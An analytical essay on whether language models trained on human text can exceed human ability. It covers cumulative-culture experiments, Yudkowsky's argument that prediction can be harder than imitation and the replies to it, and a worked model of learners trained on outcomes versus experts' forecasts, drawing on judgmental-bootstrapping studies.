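Cumulative culture requires change as well as copying, since perfect copying would leave every generation where the last one was. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* (2025) describes it as the accumulation of changes over many generations until people do things that no individual could have invented alone.

For example, different makers' bows vary because of mistakes, different wood or deliberate experiments, and most of the changes make a bow worse. Young hunters copy the bow that kills the most game or the maker with the best reputation, without needing to know which feature made the difference. Their children start from the improved bow instead of a plain stick. Researchers call this the ratchet effect, because the improvement doesn't slip back. It depends on accurate transmission. Teaching and language make improvements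 more likely to accumulate, according to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a 2024 review of laboratory work.

Recombination speeds this up, because people can chain techniques together, combine parts of old ones, or put an old one to a new use. Ten techniques can form 45 pairs and twenty can form 190, so the number of things to try grows faster than the stock of techniques. Most pairs will be useless, but selective copying removes those too.

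A group with more learners is more likely to improve a technique and less likely to lose it. If each learner independently has a 10 percent chance of finding an improvement, the chance that at least one of them does is 10 percent in a generation with one learner, 41 percent with five and 88 percent with twenty. If each learner independently has a 30 percent chance of failing to master an inherited technique, a group with one learner per generation has a 30 percent chance of losing it each generation. With five learners, all of them fail only about once in 400 generations.

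Real learners watch one another, so they are not independent. That may be why the 2024 review reports an advantage for partly connected groups as well as for larger ones. If everyone immediately copies the same expert, they have fewer different ideas to combine.

### Better wheels without better understanding?

In 2019, Maxime Derex and colleagues published the best-known experiment on improvement without understanding. Participants tried to make a four-spoked wheel roll faster down a one-meter track by moving a weight along each spoke. They were French students, arranged in 14 chains of five. Each student made five attempts, then passed the last two settings and their speeds to the next person in the chain. Each also took a ten-question test on which of two wheels would roll faster.

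The wheels got much better over five generations, but the students' understanding apparently didn't. The average speed on the final attempt rose from 123.6 meters per hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth, out of a possible 154 or so. The average test score was 4.60 out of 10 in the first generation and 4.47 in the fifth.

In another 14 chains, students could pass on a written theory of the wheel along with their settings, but this did not noticeably speed up improvement. The wheel's speed depended on how far the weights were from the axle and where the center of mass was. Only 6 of the 56 students who inherited a theory got one that covered both factors. Those who inherited a theory about one factor came to understand that factor better and the other worse.

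In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, François Osiurak, a psychologist in Lyon, describes a possible flaw he noticed in the test. Students could answer "Wheel 1", "Wheel 2" or "No difference", and "No difference" was always wrong. A student who assumed that each answer would be right about equally often might choose "No difference" on a third of the questions and lose those points. Osiurak's team rebuilt the wheel, wrote longer tests without that option and added a control group that never used the wheel. This time, understanding rose along with the wheel's speed.

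Högberg, Lombard and colleagues ran a third version of the experiment in Gothenburg with 90 people (*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, 2024). The wheels got faster again. Scores on the ten questions rose only slightly and did not correlate with wheel speed. The theories people wrote did correlate with it, and they improved over the first four generations. They got worse in the fifth, whose members knew their theories would not be passed on. The researchers concluded that the questions tested people on comparing wheels, although they had practiced building them.

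All three teams found that the wheels improved. Whether understanding also improved depended on how the researchers measured it, so the well-known finding that understanding stayed flat is not secure. But the Lyon result does not show that understanding caused the improvement, since people who inherit a good wheel may learn about wheels from it.

Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex, in *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution of technology*, addressed this by varying whether the task could be understood. They recruited 900 people for two experiments, again in chains of five. One group adjusted the weights on a simulated wheel and watched it roll. A second moved four abstract sliders that followed the same hidden physics. A third moved sliders whose 20,736 possible settings had randomly shuffled payoffs, so reasoning could not help them.

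Payoffs rose even in the shuffled version, by about 1.3 pence per generation in the first experiment, where the maximum was 40 pence. Among people with abstract sliders, those whose sliders followed the physics earned about 11 pence more on average than those with shuffled payoffs. Part of this advantage was luck, because people like symmetrical settings and a symmetrical wheel always rolls. The second experiment removed that luck, and the advantage shrank to about 4 pence, most of it from the first three generations. Watching the wheel roll gave no measurable benefit over moving abstract sliders.

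This is the best evidence of the group, and it partly supports both sides. People can improve without understanding, and this is close to a mathematical certainty, since people who see payoffs and keep the better settings will tend to do better over time even if the payoffs are random. But when there was something to understand, people did better from the start, and reasoning helped least when they were already near a good solution, which doesn't fit the idea that people copy blindly.

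Even good copying can fail if everyone finds the same wrong idea attractive. In *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions*, Saral, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked 480 people to feed nine virtual plants with blue, yellow or red nutrients. The best solution was to give each plant one blue nutrient, the cheapest kind. When all the plants were gray, scores rose by about 17 points per generation. When the plants had colors, people matched the nutrients to the colors, giving red to red plants and a mixture of red and blue to purple ones. Matching cost about five times as much as the best solution, and scores did not rise significantly.

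People in the colored version were no worse at choosing whom to copy, picking the highest scorer 78 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent in the gray version. But they tried fewer different solutions, so they had fewer to choose from when copying. The researchers compare this to bloodletting, which persisted for centuries even though it didn't work. Cumulative culture therefore doesn't guarantee that people inherit good solutions.

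### Does copying need reasoning?

Osiurak's more general objection is that a rich technical environment is useless to someone who can't take it in or improve on it. In *The elephant in the room*, Osiurak and Reynaud (2020) quote a claim by Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Henrich that no one is smart enough to acquire all the information needed to survive in any single habitat. They accept this but add that everyone is smart enough to acquire each *piece* of it.

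They call this ability technical reasoning, meaning reasoning about the physical properties of objects. Someone who has cut a tomato with a knife can work out that a saw will cut a board, because both require moving something hard and sharp against something softer. They think only humans have this ability and that cumulative technology originates in it, with social learning as a powerful catalyst.

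Copying a craft probably involves more than memorizing movements. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, a 2015 basket-making experiment, found that teaching was useful but not essential, and credited causal reasoning with helping people plan and build their first baskets. In 2025, *The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others* reported that brain regions associated with technical reasoning are active when people watch someone make a tool, although brain activity alone can't show that the reasoning is necessary.

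Derex and Boyd, in *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*, replied that a technology can improve without its users understanding it better, and that they had never denied a role for reasoning. They also objected that Osiurak and Reynaud ignore how much time it takes to learn alone. Even if someone could work out how to build an Inuit kayak from driftwood and sealskin, which Derex and Boyd doubted, that person would not have time to reinvent warm clothes, harpoons and everything else that Arctic life requires. They cited experiments in which children struggled to invent even simple tools but made them easily after a demonstration.

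The two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest, since both accept that people reason and inherit most of their technology. They disagree about which ability came first in evolution and which one separates humans from other animals. The argument that human competence is mostly inherited doesn't depend on the answer, but it does require learners who can make sense of what they inherit. Osiurak and Reynaud are right that culture doesn't automatically give learners this ability.

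Reasoning matters more when conditions change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* points out that copying a technique without knowing its purpose works as long as conditions stay the same. If the usual wood runs out, a bow maker who knows why that wood was good can look for a substitute.

When conditions change, people can partly adapt by changing what they pass on. In a 2025 experiment reported in *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning*, people playing a fishing game passed advice to their successors. Players in stable conditions mostly passed on which bait to use, while those whose conditions changed between generations learned to pass on which fish to aim for and leave the choice of bait to the next player. But many players in changing conditions still recommended bait that no longer worked, and only the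 groups in stable conditions improved over six generations.

### Somebody had to find it first

Every inherited technique had to originate somehow, so inheritance can't explain all of human competence. Sutton could accept everything Henrich says about manioc and reply that trial and error produced the techniques in the first place.

Defenders of cumulative culture answer that the original work was usually the sum of small changes by many people, often made without a good reason, and that later people kept the ones that helped. This is plausible for bows but harder to believe about a theory in physics, where a random change to an equation almost always produces nonsense. *Limits to Learning*, an essay on the prospects of AI, applies the argument to physics anyway. It argues that Einstein lived in a culture that already had Maxwell's equations, Riemannian geometry and the Michelson-Morley experiment,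 and that he happened to be the first person to combine them. But many physicists knew most of that material and did not find general relativity. Einstein needed the inherited ideas, but that doesn't mean it was luck that he chose the right ones and combined them in the right way.

Even more important for the ceiling claim, participants in all these experiments learned from outcomes and their own trials as well as from other people's outputs. Those in the wheel chains inherited settings along with the resulting speeds, then built five wheels of their own. Those feeding plants saw their predecessors' scores and got a new score after every attempt. The experiments show that outputs save a learner most of the work, but not that someone could reach the same level from outputs alone, so they support a weaker conclusion than the one in the four-step argument.

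A strong form of the view holds that individual intelligence matters little. *Limits to Learning* says outright that the difference in individual intelligence between humans and chimpanzees is "small to none", and that humans pulled ahead because evolution programmed them to imitate. The essay also suggests that a cat's brain could be about as good a language model as GPT-4 if someone could set its connections directly. Henrich sometimes sounds similar. He told CIFAR that people owe their success to how well they learn from one another and not to "raw brainpower", and the economist Tyler Cowen's podcast, Conversations with Tyler, introduced him as someone who thinks intelligence is overrated.

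The evidence doesn't support the strong form. The toddler comparison is too coarse to establish it, and people in the slider experiments did much better when they had something to reason about. The strong form also presents social learning and individual intelligence as competing explanations, when the two may have evolved together. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean ones, under similar conditions in zoos. The Sumatrans were better at solving problems. With only two species, other differences between them could explain this result, but it is what we would expect if evolving to learn from others also improves learning alone.

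The modest form of this claim is that people apply their intelligence mainly to inherited material. Derex and Boyd's position is close to this, and the evidence for it is good. A surgeon did not discover anesthesia, antiseptics or the circulation of the blood, and could not have discovered all three in a lifetime. Nobody concludes that the surgeon is less intelligent than the people who did. So the fact that a model learned from what people produced does not by itself show that it cannot do what people do. But a surgeon has also spent years in operating rooms seeing what happened to the patients, which a model trained only on text has not done.

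## The case that predicting text can demand more than writing it

Surgeons can write down what happened to their patients because they saw it, but a model in pretraining has to predict what they wrote without having seen it. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) built a general argument on this difference. He asked readers to imagine sitting in a box and predicting the next word of everything on the internet. He thinks this task can demand more intelligence than the smartest person who wrote any of the text had, because an author may write anything, whereas a predictor has to foresee what the author did write.

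### Prime factors, passwords and murderers

Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors, as in "8633, 89, 97". The person who made the list picked 89 and 97 and multiplied them. A model predicting the text from left to right gets 8633 first and has to factor it to predict the 89. If the page gave the primes first, the model would only have to multiply them.

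We can measure loss in bits here by using base-2 logarithms instead of natural ones. A continuation that the model gave a probability of one half adds 1 bit to the loss, and one with a probability of a quarter adds 2. If the primes have 300 digits each, a computer can still multiply them in an instant, but no published method could recover them from the product in a reasonable time. A model that can't factor the product has to spread its probability over so many candidates that its loss on the first prime is nearly 1,000 bits, while a model that could factor it would have almost no loss.

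Yudkowsky's other example is a list of hashes and passwords. A hash function turns a text into a short string and is easy to compute but, by design, hard to reverse. The list's writer can choose a password, compute its hash and put the hash in front. A forger who only had to produce a typical-looking list could do the same, but a predictor sees the hash first and has to work backward to the password. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out in a comment that the forger loses this advantage if given the beginning of the text and asked for a convincing continuation. So prediction is harder than forgery only when the forger chooses the whole text.

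The most extreme example is a person who makes up words and says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". Saying "mongo" takes no effort, but giving it a probability of 20 percent in advance would take an astonishing understanding of the speaker. Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, replied that a mind with limited resources wouldn't use them on predicting such words. He compared it to trying to predict lottery numbers, a goal that reveals very little about a person's abilities. His objection seems right, and it also applies to 300-digit primes. The argument would have no practical importance if every prediction that demanded more than human ability were also hopeless.

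In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to predict a program's output. The program started with a random string of 32 zeros and ones and applied a simple rule four times, updating each digit based on its own value and those of its two neighbors. Some of the starting digits were hidden from the models. The program only had to apply the rule, while the models also had to infer the hidden digits from the part of the output they had already seen.

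The models reached the lowest possible loss, but the computation they needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden digits, as if they were trying every combination. Ten hidden digits have 1,024 combinations and twenty have more than a million. In an easier version, a program generated sequences from a table of how often each of eight symbols follows each of the others, and the researchers hid part of the table from the models. The models learned to estimate the hidden part from the sequence so far, while the program did no estimating because it had the whole table.

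This is a small artificial example, but it refutes the general claim that a model can learn only what the process behind its data already contained. The experiment with hidden digits equally supports the other side, since it shows how quickly the computation needed for such inference can become unmanageable.

Finzi and colleagues connect their work to a remark about murder mysteries by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. When the text names the criminal near the end, a model that predicts the name from the evidence has solved the case, whereas the author may have picked the murderer first and planted the clues afterward. A model could also do fairly well by learning that detective novelists often choose the least suspicious character.

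### Text that reports what happened

Honest researchers can't choose the results they report. Yudkowsky cites the results sections of papers, along with news stories, as text whose next words depend on events that perhaps no person could have foreseen.

A small calculation shows how training rewards foresight. Suppose a paper describes a new drug and then reports that the patients' liver enzymes either "rose" or "fell". A model that can't tell which word is coming gives each a probability of one half, and its loss is 1 bit. Another model has learned enough pharmacology to favor one word with 90 percent confidence, and it is right nine times out of ten. Its loss is 0.15 bits when it is right and 3.32 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.47. Learning the pharmacology therefore lowers its average loss by about 0.53 bits per finding.

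That is a real reward, but a tiny one in a large body of text. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, gave a model extra training on 1.3 billion tokens from neuroscience publications. In that collection, saving 0.53 bits on one finding lowers the average loss by 0.0000000004 bits per token. Saving as much on a million findings would lower it by 0.0004, and a slight improvement at placing commas could lower it by the same amount. So a model can have an excellent average loss and still be bad at predicting experimental results, and it could get much better at predicting them with little change in its average loss.

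The layout of scientific papers weakens the incentive further. The abstract usually states the result, so a model that reads from the beginning has little left to predict in the results section. The hard part is predicting the result in the abstract, after a sentence or two about the methods.

Luo and colleagues tested language models on 200 abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. They made a second version of each abstract with a changed result, for example by turning a decrease into an increase, and counted a model as choosing whichever version had the lower average loss per token. The 15 models chose the original abstract 81.4 percent of the time on average, compared with 63.4 percent for 171 neuroscience experts and 50 percent for guessing.

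The models did much worse when they had only the altered sentences, so they were also using the background and methods, not relying only on whether an abstract read naturally. The researchers also found no sign that the models had memorized the abstracts. This is good evidence that learning to predict papers produces some ability to predict experiments, and that this ability can exceed that of individual experts, at least when somebody has narrowed the possibilities to two.

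Results are much worse when nobody has done that narrowing. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the results of 405 experiments in physics, chemistry and biology published after March 2025. Some questions were multiple choice, while others required a number or an explanation. The models got between 14 and 26 percent right, and human experts about 20 percent. On Scale Labs' leaderboard, Gemini 3 Pro scored about 25 percent and GPT-5.2 about 21. Both models are now old, and they had been through all three kinds of training, so their scores can't show what text alone makes possible. They do show that a model could be excellent at predicting text and still usually fail to predict what an experiment would find.

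### The structure behind all the texts

Yudkowsky's examples mostly concern one text at a time. The pseudonymous forum author janus had already made a broader claim about all the training texts together. According to janus, the upper limit on what a model can learn is "the conditional structure of the universe implicated by their sum", rather than the ability of the most capable author. The quoted phrase means whatever regularities in the world connect the things the texts describe.

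For example, a ship's log might record a storm, a farmer's diary might mention heavy rain two days later, and a newspaper farther inland might report a flood. None of the writers needs to know how storms cross the region, but a model that worked this out would predict all three texts better. The limit on what a good enough learner could get from the texts is therefore far above any one writer's knowledge, though Janus conceded that extracting such knowledge might not be trivial.

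*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, illustrates the idea with Tycho Brahe, the sixteenth-century astronomer who recorded the position of Mars night after night. It imagines a model trained only on texts written up to 1601 that has to predict each entry in his journal. Mars sometimes seems to move backward across the sky, and training would strengthen whatever parts of the network could predict when this would happen, although Brahe never found the laws of planetary motion.

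But a network might predict the path of Mars well without finding those laws. Ptolemy's system of circles moving on circles gave tolerable predictions for more than a thousand years. *If Anyone Builds It* acknowledges that models trained on orbital paths have failed to apply Newtonian mechanics. It treats as a separate question whether current methods and data are enough for models to surpass their teachers.

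The argument is also weaker for text that depends only on what people decide to do. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post, titotal, imagined a model trained on every human chess game and no computer games. titotal expected it to become brilliant at predicting Magnus Carlsen's moves but still be crushed by Stockfish. Tom Shlomi replied that the order of the text could help. If the records name the winner before listing the moves, a user can write that White wins and let the model continue, which calls for winning moves instead of typical ones. This is a clever way to get better play out of human games, but titotal's answer that the model would still be matching patterns in them is fair, since a move that usually wins against people may lose to Stockfish.

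### How much does the difficulty of the task matter?

Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that a perfect predictor of text would be far smarter than a person, but doubted that this showed much about actual models. He imagined a version of rock-paper-scissors in which players see an encrypted copy of their opponent's move in advance. Playing perfectly would require breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. Yet a player who ignores the encrypted message and picks at random will win a third of the time, which takes no skill. Likewise, the difficulty of the predictions a language model gets wrong is not evidence of its ability.

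The same reasoning applies to Yudkowsky's point that a person can spend an hour on a rap verse, while a model gets only a fixed amount of computation for each word. This makes the model's task harder, but it is as good a reason to expect failure as great intelligence.

Yudkowsky ended his post by calling it a "naked mathematical truth" that GPT models train on a harder task than being a human. Kulveit objected that nobody can rank the two. Human brains also predict what their senses will deliver, and doing this perfectly would be as hard as predicting the internet perfectly. He gave the example of a friend who analyzed data from the Large Hadron Collider for the discovery of the Higgs boson, which requires a human brain to predict the combined results of enormous numbers of particle collisions.

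Comparing realistic levels of performance doesn't produce a ranking either. GPT-4 could predict text better than a person can, but it couldn't have lived a human life. Kulveit's phone could store a random 50,000-digit number and he couldn't, but he didn't conclude that the phone was smarter.

In the Alignment Forum thread under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky answered that he had meant only that being human is not enough to do GPT's task. He was arguing against people who think a model trained to imitate text can't become smarter than the text's authors. Kulveit agreed that they are wrong but still thought parts of the argument were invalid.

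Kulveit has the stronger argument about ranking, but Yudkowsky's narrower point still holds, and it is the one relevant to the ceiling claim. The loss can keep falling after a model predicts as well as a human would, so training keeps rewarding improvement beyond that level. This removes one reason to expect a ceiling at the human level, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular network, with a particular amount of text and computation, will get past it.

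### Modeling people or modeling the world

A model could predict the report of a chemistry experiment by modeling the chemistry or by modeling how a chemist would reason about it. Christiano asked which of these accounts for a model's most useful thinking. His test was to ask a model directly how a news story will turn out, then have it predict what a person would write while working out the answer step by step. If the second method gives better answers, some of the model's ability comes from copying reasoning steps that work for people and also work when the model writes them.

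The answer matters because a model that relies on copied steps would mostly inherit human methods and their blind spots, even if it applied them faster and to more facts. Christiano expected a mixture of copied reasoning and direct prediction. Direct prediction draws on much unspoken knowledge about how news stories go, but he thought copying human reasoning would be more useful for most economically valuable work. He also thought AI would transform the world well before prediction became good enough that copying no longer helped, which makes this a question for experiments.

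The neuroscience test provides a little evidence that the models were not reproducing the experts' reasoning. Luo and colleagues found that models and experts mostly struggled with different abstracts. The correlation in difficulty between models and experts was only 0.15, compared with 0.75 between pairs of models. If the models had been reasoning as the experts did, we would expect more overlap. The researchers suspect that the models combine many weak signals from across the literature, and that reasoning step by step would not help with this kind of prediction.

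The long written reasoning of the leading models of 2026 can't settle Christiano's question, because reinforcement learning on checked results has shaped it.

### What a model has learned and what it will say

A model may also learn something about the world without putting it in its answers. The economist Tom Cunningham (2023) explains this with two prompts in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*. The first is a question, "Q: where will Venus be on June the 16th?" The second is the start of an observation record, "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be".

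Suppose that the astronomers in the training text use a faulty theory that puts Venus two degrees too far east on that date, while their observation logs give its true positions. An astronomer's answer usually follows a question in the text, so the answer with the lowest expected loss is two degrees off. The words "was observed to be" come before a recorded observation, so the best prediction there is the true position. A model that had found the real pattern in the logs should therefore answer the two prompts differently. Someone who tried only the question would conclude that the model could predict Venus's position no better than the astronomers could.

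Cunningham describes five ways he thinks imitators can beat people. The example illustrates one of them, which is that a model may start with better assumptions about what patterns to expect. He extends the example to scientific data with a pattern that no scientist has noticed. The model should answer that no pattern is known if asked about one, because a scientist would say so, but it may still follow the pattern if asked to continue the data. Researchers could then find the pattern by studying the model's predictions. Cunningham acknowledges that he has no clear case of a language model doing this.

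Yudkowsky similarly argues that an actress playing a careless person has to know which mistakes that person would make, but doesn't have to be careless herself. Kulveit replies that the simplest way to predict a systematic mistake is often to reproduce the faulty process behind it. A model that does this may not have a better answer than the wrong one it gives. For example, it could use the astronomers' bad theory to compute Venus's position when asked, and continue the logs by a separate method that never corrects the theory.

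So anyone who claims a model has hidden knowledge should have to show how to get it out. Luo and colleagues did this to some extent by comparing losses instead of asking the models which abstract was real. They also found that models with only pretraining did two to four percentage points better than versions trained for conversation, and suspected that this training had interfered with scientific inference. The difference is small, but it is consistent with Cunningham's argument.

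Measures of confidence differ in a similar way. In the neuroscience test, the model was more likely to be right when the gap between its losses on the two abstracts was bigger. Sehwag and colleagues instead asked models to state how confident they were and whether an outcome was predictable without doing the experiment. The models' accuracy stayed at about 20 percent whatever they answered, while human experts' accuracy rose from about 5 percent on outcomes they considered unpredictable to about 80 percent on those they considered most predictable. The models may have had useful information about their own reliability that they didn't report, but Sehwag and colleagues also used different models and much harder questions, so this comparison can't establish that.

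Later training can widen or narrow the gap. Raters who believe the faulty theory of Venus would make the model give the wrong position more consistently. A reward based on where Venus actually appeared would teach the model to give the true position even when somebody asks.

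## Learning to predict the stock market from data or from analysts' opinions

Someone who wanted a computer to predict share prices would probably train it on company accounts, sales figures and old prices, together with how each share's price later changed. Training it only on stock analysts' opinions would seem perverse, because the analysts have already interpreted the evidence, sometimes wrongly. A supporter of the ceiling claim can argue that language models are in the same position, because they learn what people concluded about the world when they should be learning from the evidence those people used and what happened next.

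The Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine has drawn a similar contrast since 2020, though about investing rather than the limits of intelligence. His Money Stuff column *There’s a Robot Warren Buffett ETF* (2024) repeats his early idea that an investment firm could train GPT-2 on its analysts' memos and have it write a new one. He called this "a dumb and unnecessary complication", since a computer could look directly for what rising shares have in common. *Robots Will Write the Macro Forecasts* (2025) describes the direct approach as training a neural network on historical share data, and the indirect one as using a language model that somebody else has trained to predict text. In *ChatGPT Can’t Pick the Stocks* (2026), the indirect approach consists of subscribing to ChatGPT, telling it that it is a brilliant portfolio manager and asking which shares will go up.

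The idea was half a joke, but in September 2024 a company called Intelligent Alpha launched a fund based on it. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are told to emulate famous investors and propose the fund's holdings, though a human analyst chooses the investors, writes the instructions and reviews the results. Levine wondered what it would mean if imitating such people were easier than learning from the market. A small calculation shows when imitation can be easier.

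### Three learners

Suppose three learners have to predict a share's return over the next year. Learner A gets figures on many companies, such as their profits, debts and sales growth, along with the return each company's shares later earned. Learner B gets the same figures, but with an analyst's forecast in place of each return. Learner C gets only the forecasts.

Suppose a company's figures justify expecting a return of 6 percent, the predictable part of its return. Unforeseeable events add noise with a standard deviation of 10 points, so the actual return falls between −4 and 16 percent about two-thirds of the time. The analysts share an upward bias of 2 points, so their average forecast is 8 percent. Individual analysts' forecasts vary around that average with a standard deviation of 3 points.

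With enough examples, a learner that minimizes squared error learns to predict the average of the answers in its training data. For companies with these figures, A's answers average 6, so A converges to the truth. B converges to 8, because the analysts' separate errors cancel out but their shared bias does not. C can also reach 8 if it has many forecasts for this company to average. But for a company that no analyst covers, C can only predict the average forecast for all companies. If the predictable part differs between companies with a standard deviation of 5 points, that prediction has an expected squared error of 5² + 2², or 29.

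A single analyst's expected squared error, measured against the predictable part, is 2² + 3², or 13. B's error falls toward 4 as it gets more examples. B therefore becomes more accurate than the analysts it copied, without training on any share prices, so an imitator can outperform the people it imitates. The error the analysts have in common still limits how accurate B can get. Cunningham distinguishes beating the typical person from beating the average of everyone's answers. B beats the typical analyst, but at best it ties with the average of all their forecasts.

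B also learns faster than A at first. In a regression, the expected error from noise is about the noise's variance divided by n, the number of observations per fitted parameter. A parameter is a number the learner has to estimate, such as how much weight to give to debt. With 200 companies and 20 parameters, n is 10. A's expected error is therefore about 100/n, and B's is about 4 + 9/n.

| Observations per parameter (n) | A, learning from outcomes | B, learning from forecasts |
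|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 23 | 4.35 | 4.39 |
| 100 | 1 | 4.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 4.01 |

The learner trained on opinions is more accurate at first, but A, which is trained on outcomes, overtakes it at about n = 23 observations per parameter. That number is the difference between the two noise variances divided by the square of the analysts' shared bias, or (100 − 9)/4. If the bias were 1 point, A would need about 91 observations per parameter to catch up, and if it were 4 points, about 6. With no shared bias, A would never catch up, although both learners would keep getting closer to the truth.

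A learner that uses both opinions and outcomes can do better than either A or B. With 100 companies and 10 parameters, A's error is 10 and B's is 4.9. Suppose B also gets the 100 actual returns, but uses them only to estimate how much too high the forecasts are on average. This correction removes the 4 points of error that came from the shared bias. It adds about 100/100, or 1, because the estimate is based on 100 noisy returns. B's error falls to a little under 2. Developers do something loosely similar when they follow pretraining with reinforcement learning on checked results.

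The learner needs few outcomes to correct the shared bias in this example because the bias is a single number. If analysts overrate fashionable companies and underrate dull ones, the learner has more to estimate, so it needs more outcomes. That kind of bias also does more damage because it can change which of ten shares looks best, which a constant 2 points of optimism doesn't do.

In 2020, Levine suggested using outcomes more crudely, by training GPT-2 only on the memos whose recommendations had succeeded. Suppose half the memos recommend shares with an expected return of 5 percent, and half recommend shares with an expected return of −5 percent. With the same noise as before, the good picks go up 69 percent of the time and the bad ones 31 percent. If the firm keeps only the memos whose shares went up, 31 percent of its training data will still be bad advice.

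### Copies of experts that beat the experts

Psychologists built learners like B long before language models existed. They had an expert judge many cases, fitted a formula that predicted the judgments from the information the expert had used, and then used the formula in place of the expert. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001), a review of the method, cites three studies in which it improved companies' production decisions.

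*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) used ratings from 29 clinical psychologists, who had read the results of a personality questionnaire for 861 psychiatric patients and rated each patient from least to most psychotic. All the patients already had a diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the questionnaire's 11 scores to each psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses. He then compared both the psychologist's ratings and the formula's with the diagnoses.

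The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical formula had one of 0.31. The formula was more accurate than the psychologist it was modeled on in 86 percent of cases, and in 72 percent when Goldberg built the formulas from a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest. But a simple formula derived from actual diagnoses, which is learner A's approach, had a correlation of 0.44.

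The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings scored 0.35, better than the typical psychologist, and a formula fitted to that average scored slightly lower, at 0.33. We would expect this if the formulas help mainly by removing noise, since averaging had already removed most of it.

Goldberg's equations also let us estimate how much of the remaining error the psychologists shared. The best possible weighted sum of the scores correlated 0.46 with the diagnoses. The typical psychologist's formula correlated 0.68 with that best formula, and 0.68 × 0.46 gives the 0.31 correlation between the psychologist's formula and the diagnoses. The psychologist's ratings were less accurate than the formula because people don't apply their own rules consistently. This inconsistency multiplied the 0.31 by about 0.77, and skill that a weighted sum can't capture added about 0.05, which gives roughly the 0.28 that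 Goldberg observed.

The combined judgments of the 29 psychologists had an agreement of 0.72 with the best formula, hardly higher than the 0.68 for one of them. If their mistakes in weighing the scores had been independent, averaging should have raised agreement to about 0.98, so most of their disagreement with the formula probably came from shared bias. Goldberg quotes the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser, who warned that if judges share misconceptions about what the information is worth, a model of the judges will have them too.

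In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) asked whether the formulas had copied anything valuable from the experts' judgment. Dawes and a colleague made formulas with random weights but gave each weight the right sign, so that good grades, for example, always counted in a student's favor. Across five studies, these formulas did about as well on average as formulas fitted to experts' judgments.

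One of the five examples concerned admissions to the University of Oregon's graduate program in psychology. The admissions committee's ratings correlated 0.19 with the faculty's later ratings of the students, although Dawes could make this comparison for only 23 of the 111 students. Dawes also tested formulas that combined test scores, grades and the selectivity of the student's college. Their correlations with the later faculty ratings were 0.25 with weights fitted to the committee's ratings, 0.38 with weights fitted to the later faculty ratings, 0.39 on average with random weights, and 0.48 with equal weights.

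Equal weights beat the regression because the regression had data on too few students. Dawes estimates that a regression needs 15 or 20 cases per predictor before it does better than equal weights. That is close to the crossover at 23 in the example, although the example compares the regression with a copy of the analysts instead of equal weights.

Dawes concluded that experts know what to look for but are bad at combining what they find. Dawes recounts a study of Hodgkin's disease in which expert doctors recorded features of biopsies from 193 patients, then rated the overall severity of each patient's disease. The ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but the recorded features did predict survival once a researcher fitted a regression to the outcomes. A learner trained on the doctors' ratings would have learned almost nothing about survival, while one trained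 on their notes and the patients' outcomes would have learned something the doctors didn't know. Which of the two a language model resembles depends on how much of that kind of notes and outcomes its training text includes.

Of these studies, the closest to stock market prediction is Libby (1976), in which 43 loan officers predicted which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. They classified 74 percent of the firms correctly, and formulas fitted to their answers classified 72 percent correctly, so copying the officers seemed to lose some accuracy. Goldberg then rescaled some badly skewed financial ratios and found that 72 percent of the formulas beat the loan officers they were fitted to. Dawes noted that the ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80 percent of the firms correctly.

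Camerer's *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* (1981) concluded that modeling a judge improves the judgments slightly under almost any realistic conditions. In Goldberg's data, modeling the judges added 0.03, while learning from actual diagnoses added 0.16. Those formulas were weighted sums of a handful of numbers, and a network that learns from millions of writers can pick up far more. The studies show that an imitator can beat the people it imitates, but they didn't measure by how much a language model could.

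### Machines as share forecasters

*From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) describes an "AI analyst" for shares that resembles learner A. It learned from companies' financial figures and written disclosures, and from economic indicators. It beat most human analysts at forecasting share prices, and following its forecasts earned more than following theirs.

In a 2022 draft, Cao and colleagues found that people kept more of an advantage when a company was complex and had many intangible assets, while the machine did best when there was a lot of clear information to process. The example with three learners leaves this out because all three get the same figures. A real analyst may have talked to the customers of a software company whose value hardly appears in its accounts. Cao and colleagues also found that people and the machine complemented each other, so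 the analysts' opinions contained information that the company data did not.

It is harder to tell whether language models learn from data or from opinions, because their training data mixes figures, forecasts and outcomes. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had the same biases as human investors. They used 1,283 contests from Forcerank, a website where people ranked ten shares by how well they expected them to do in the coming week. For each contest, they gave GPT-4o the previous 12 weeks of returns for the ten shares, without the companies' names, and had it make its own ranking.

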